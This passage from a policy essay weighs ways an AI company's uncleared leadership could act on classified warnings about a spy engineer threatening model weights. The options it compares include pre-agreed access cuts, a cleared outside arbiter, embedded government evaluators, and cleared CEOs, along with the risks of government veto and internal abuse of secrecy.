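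A list drawn up in March may not fit a threat that arises in October. If the engineer has already hidden a program in the cluster, for example, revoking his access will not remove it. Officials may also come to use the list whenever they like. The company can guard against this by making every step expire automatically and by capping the number of alerts it will accept each year without a fuller explanation. But the CEO will still have to decide what to do when the 14 days end and the suspect is due back.

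### A cleared outsider

A lawyer or retired judge from outside the company could read the evidence and tell the CEO only whether it supported the request. Britain has used cleared lawyers called special advocates in some immigration and terrorism cases since the late 1990s. They see secret evidence against a person and argue on his behalf, but once they have seen it, they generally need permission to discuss the case with him.

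An uncleared leader can learn a lot from an arbiter's one-word answer. In the earlier example with invented error rates, an engineer named by an agency had a 7.4% chance of being a foreign agent. Suppose an arbiter upholds 90% of correct warnings and 10% of wrong ones. The chance rises to about 42% if she upholds the warning about this engineer and falls to about 0.9% if she rejects it.

In that example, the threshold for moving the engineer to other work was 0.4%, so even 0.9% would justify it. The CEO can therefore take that step without an arbiter, but she needs one before dismissing him or refusing him a promotion, for which 42% would be weak grounds. The arbiter would therefore help the engineer most, since he has nobody else to test the evidence for him. The arbiter could also keep a sealed record in case a court later asks whether the company acted reasonably.

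The arbiter would still depend on the government, which decides whether to clear her and whether to show her a particular file. If she rejected too many requests, agencies might stop working with her. The NSA once dropped a phone company because its general counsel wanted an outside legal opinion, so this fear is realistic. A standing panel would be more independent, particularly if its members served fixed terms and the company chose among them. It would also be faster because its members would already be cleared, and nobody could clear a new lawyer in the week when a theft is expected.

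### Government evaluators inside the company

On 19 November 2026, two Democrats and a Republican in Congress published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

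The sponsors' summary of the bill, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes provisions for safety frameworks, incident reports and due process for companies, but does not mention clearances. The bill is mainly about dangerous models and was not written to solve the problem of uncleared CEOs, but it could change that problem in two ways.

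A cleared evaluator could run the NSA's secret benchmark on an unreleased model in the company's building. After the engineers tried to fix a dangerous ability, she could repeat the test the same afternoon and tell them whether the fix had worked, without showing them the questions. The NSA might limit how often she did this, to protect its threshold.

She would also have simpler loyalties than a cleared employee. Everyone in the building would know she worked for the government, and the company could not fire her for an unwelcome report.

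Executives would reasonably worry about what else a government evaluator reported. If the government had kept evaluators inside Anthropic in February 2026, they would have been working in a company it was trying to punish. Congress could restrict evaluators to testing and make it a crime to pass on anything else, as it does for officials who handle trade secrets. That would help, though a company might struggle to prove a breach.

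The promise of due process would also be hard to keep if the government blocked a model because of a classified test. To contest the decision, the company would need someone allowed to see the result, and might hire the cleared outside lawyer after all.

Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would have independent organizations rather than government staff test models. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These testers and auditors would also need clearances to use the secret benchmark. The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt models almost immediately.

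| Arrangement | What it does best | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared CEO and chair | Lets the person in charge question the evidence | Compartments; threats close to the CEO | Long vetting; limits on who can lead |
| Cleared board committee | Gives the head of security someone above the CEO | The first few hours; uncleared directors | Some directors can't explain their votes |
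| Short read-in | Informs one hard decision quickly | The agency chooses the evidence | Another person with a secret to keep |
| Duty to supply a tear line | Informs the whole leadership | Warnings that agencies never send | Some danger to sources |
| Agreed responses | Protects the weights within hours | Any step that isn't on the list | Regular disruption of work |
| Cleared outsider | Tests the case against an employee | The CEO still can't read the evidence | Time; dependence on agency consent |
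| Government evaluators | Bring secret tests to an unreleased model | Warnings about spies | Officials inside the company |

### A veto over who runs the company

Any rule requiring an AI company to have a cleared CEO would give the government influence over the choice of CEO. After *Egan*, a board could not expect the courts to review a refusal to grant clearance. The agency could also block a candidate by delaying, because few boards would wait 18 months for an answer.

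The government already takes an interest in such choices. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that President Trump called Huang twice during his brief absence as Nvidia's chief executive, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials give the company's board assurances about Huang's return. It is unclear whether the directors accepted. If they did, those without clearances would have heard the officials' conclusion without being able to see any classified evidence behind it.

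Nothing suggests that the administration used Huang's clearance to influence the board, and it wanted the chief executive to return in that case. But an administration that wanted a chief executive to leave, perhaps because he had criticized it, could use its power to suspend his clearance to put a lot of pressure on the board. After the government's retaliation against Anthropic, AI companies have good reason to take this possibility seriously.

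The government has held the same power over defense contractors for decades, and presidents have not obviously used it to choose the contractors' chief executives. But these companies depend on government contracts and so rarely quarrel with the government in public, whereas an AI company with mostly private customers has more independence to lose.

The best protection against a veto is to limit the consequences of a refusal. If an agency refuses to clear the CEO, it should send its warnings to a cleared director, and the company should keep its CEO. Lawmakers could also give her a prompt hearing before someone outside the agency. Arnold's plan would make the veto far more powerful if "personnel" included executives, because someone who failed the vetting might have to stop working on the company's main product. Tear lines and agreed responses involve no veto, since they work with whichever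 leaders the board has chosen.

### Power over colleagues

A small cleared group can also gain power inside the company, because colleagues can't argue with "I can't tell you why". A head of security who has used the phrase honestly before could later use it dishonestly, to remove a rival or hide that his team missed an attack. He might also exaggerate the threat without meaning to, because he hears about spies every week and his colleagues don't.

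Clearing more leaders would spread the power to withhold information on need-to-know grounds but not end it. A cleared CEO could tell her board that it had no need to know. Yahoo's executives did something similar when they left their security team out of the email scanning.

A company can make abuse easier to detect without revealing any secrets. Whenever the head of security cited classified information to request a step, he could log the time, the step and the agency involved, in wording the agency had approved. Once a year, a cleared outsider would compare the log with the agency's records. The log would probably be short enough for her to check every entry. She would tell the board only how many requests were based on a real warning and whether any went further than the warning justified.

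This check depends on the agency's cooperation, and it would not reveal when the agency had exaggerated a real warning. But a head of security who knew that somebody would check every request would be much less tempted to invent one. An honest head of security would benefit too, because the board would have a reason to believe him.

### The recruited engineer under two designs

Suppose the CEO and two directors of the company in the invented scene had held clearances. On the afternoon of the warning, the head of security brings the CEO to the secure room with the agency's permission. The CEO reads that the source saw the engineer's name on a foreign service's list. The agent asks her to leave the engineer in place for three months so the FBI can see whom he meets.

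She can bargain, so she offers to keep the engineer in his job but move him to a smaller model, and the agent accepts. That evening she tells the two cleared directors, who agree. The CEO makes sure that the smaller project really is short of staff, and the engineer's manager hears about the shortage.

Now suppose the company has only the list of agreed responses, and none of its leaders has a clearance. The agent again wants the engineer left in his job. The head of security points out that an amber alert would leave the engineer employed and unsuspecting, and the agent agrees. The engineer loses access the next morning along with four colleagues. The CEO knows that somebody triggered an amber alert and whose access it covers, but not whether the alert is real.

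| | Cleared CEO and directors | Agreed responses only |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The CEO, after bargaining with the agency | The board and CEO in advance; the head of security on the day |
| Who knows the reason | The CEO, two directors and the cleared team | The cleared team |
| Who answers if the engineer is innocent | The CEO, though she can't show him the evidence | The company, for a two-week rotation that most of his colleagues have also had |
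| Who answers if he steals the model | The CEO and the two directors | The board for the list, and the head of security for the color he chose |

The second design is better for an innocent engineer, as long as the company is honest about it. Otherwise, if he sued, the company's uncleared lawyers might tell a court in good faith that he had lost his access by lot when the security team had in fact chosen him. The written policy should therefore state that the security team sometimes chooses a name. Every engineer would then know that a removal might be deliberate but probably wasn't.

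Shareholders would be better off with the first design if the model were stolen, because they could identify the people who had weighed the evidence and chosen to wait. Those people might not be allowed to defend themselves in court, but cleared investigators could at least question them. Under the second design, the directors could show that they had approved a sensible list, and the head of security could show that he had followed it. But nobody with authority over the company would have decided whether the list was enough for this particular spy.

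After two weeks, the other four get their access back. If the head of security withholds only the engineer's access, the engineer's colleagues will notice, but if he restores it, he may be handing over the model. He has to ask the CEO for something that isn't on the list, and she will ask him why. He should have spent the two weeks persuading the FBI to read her in.
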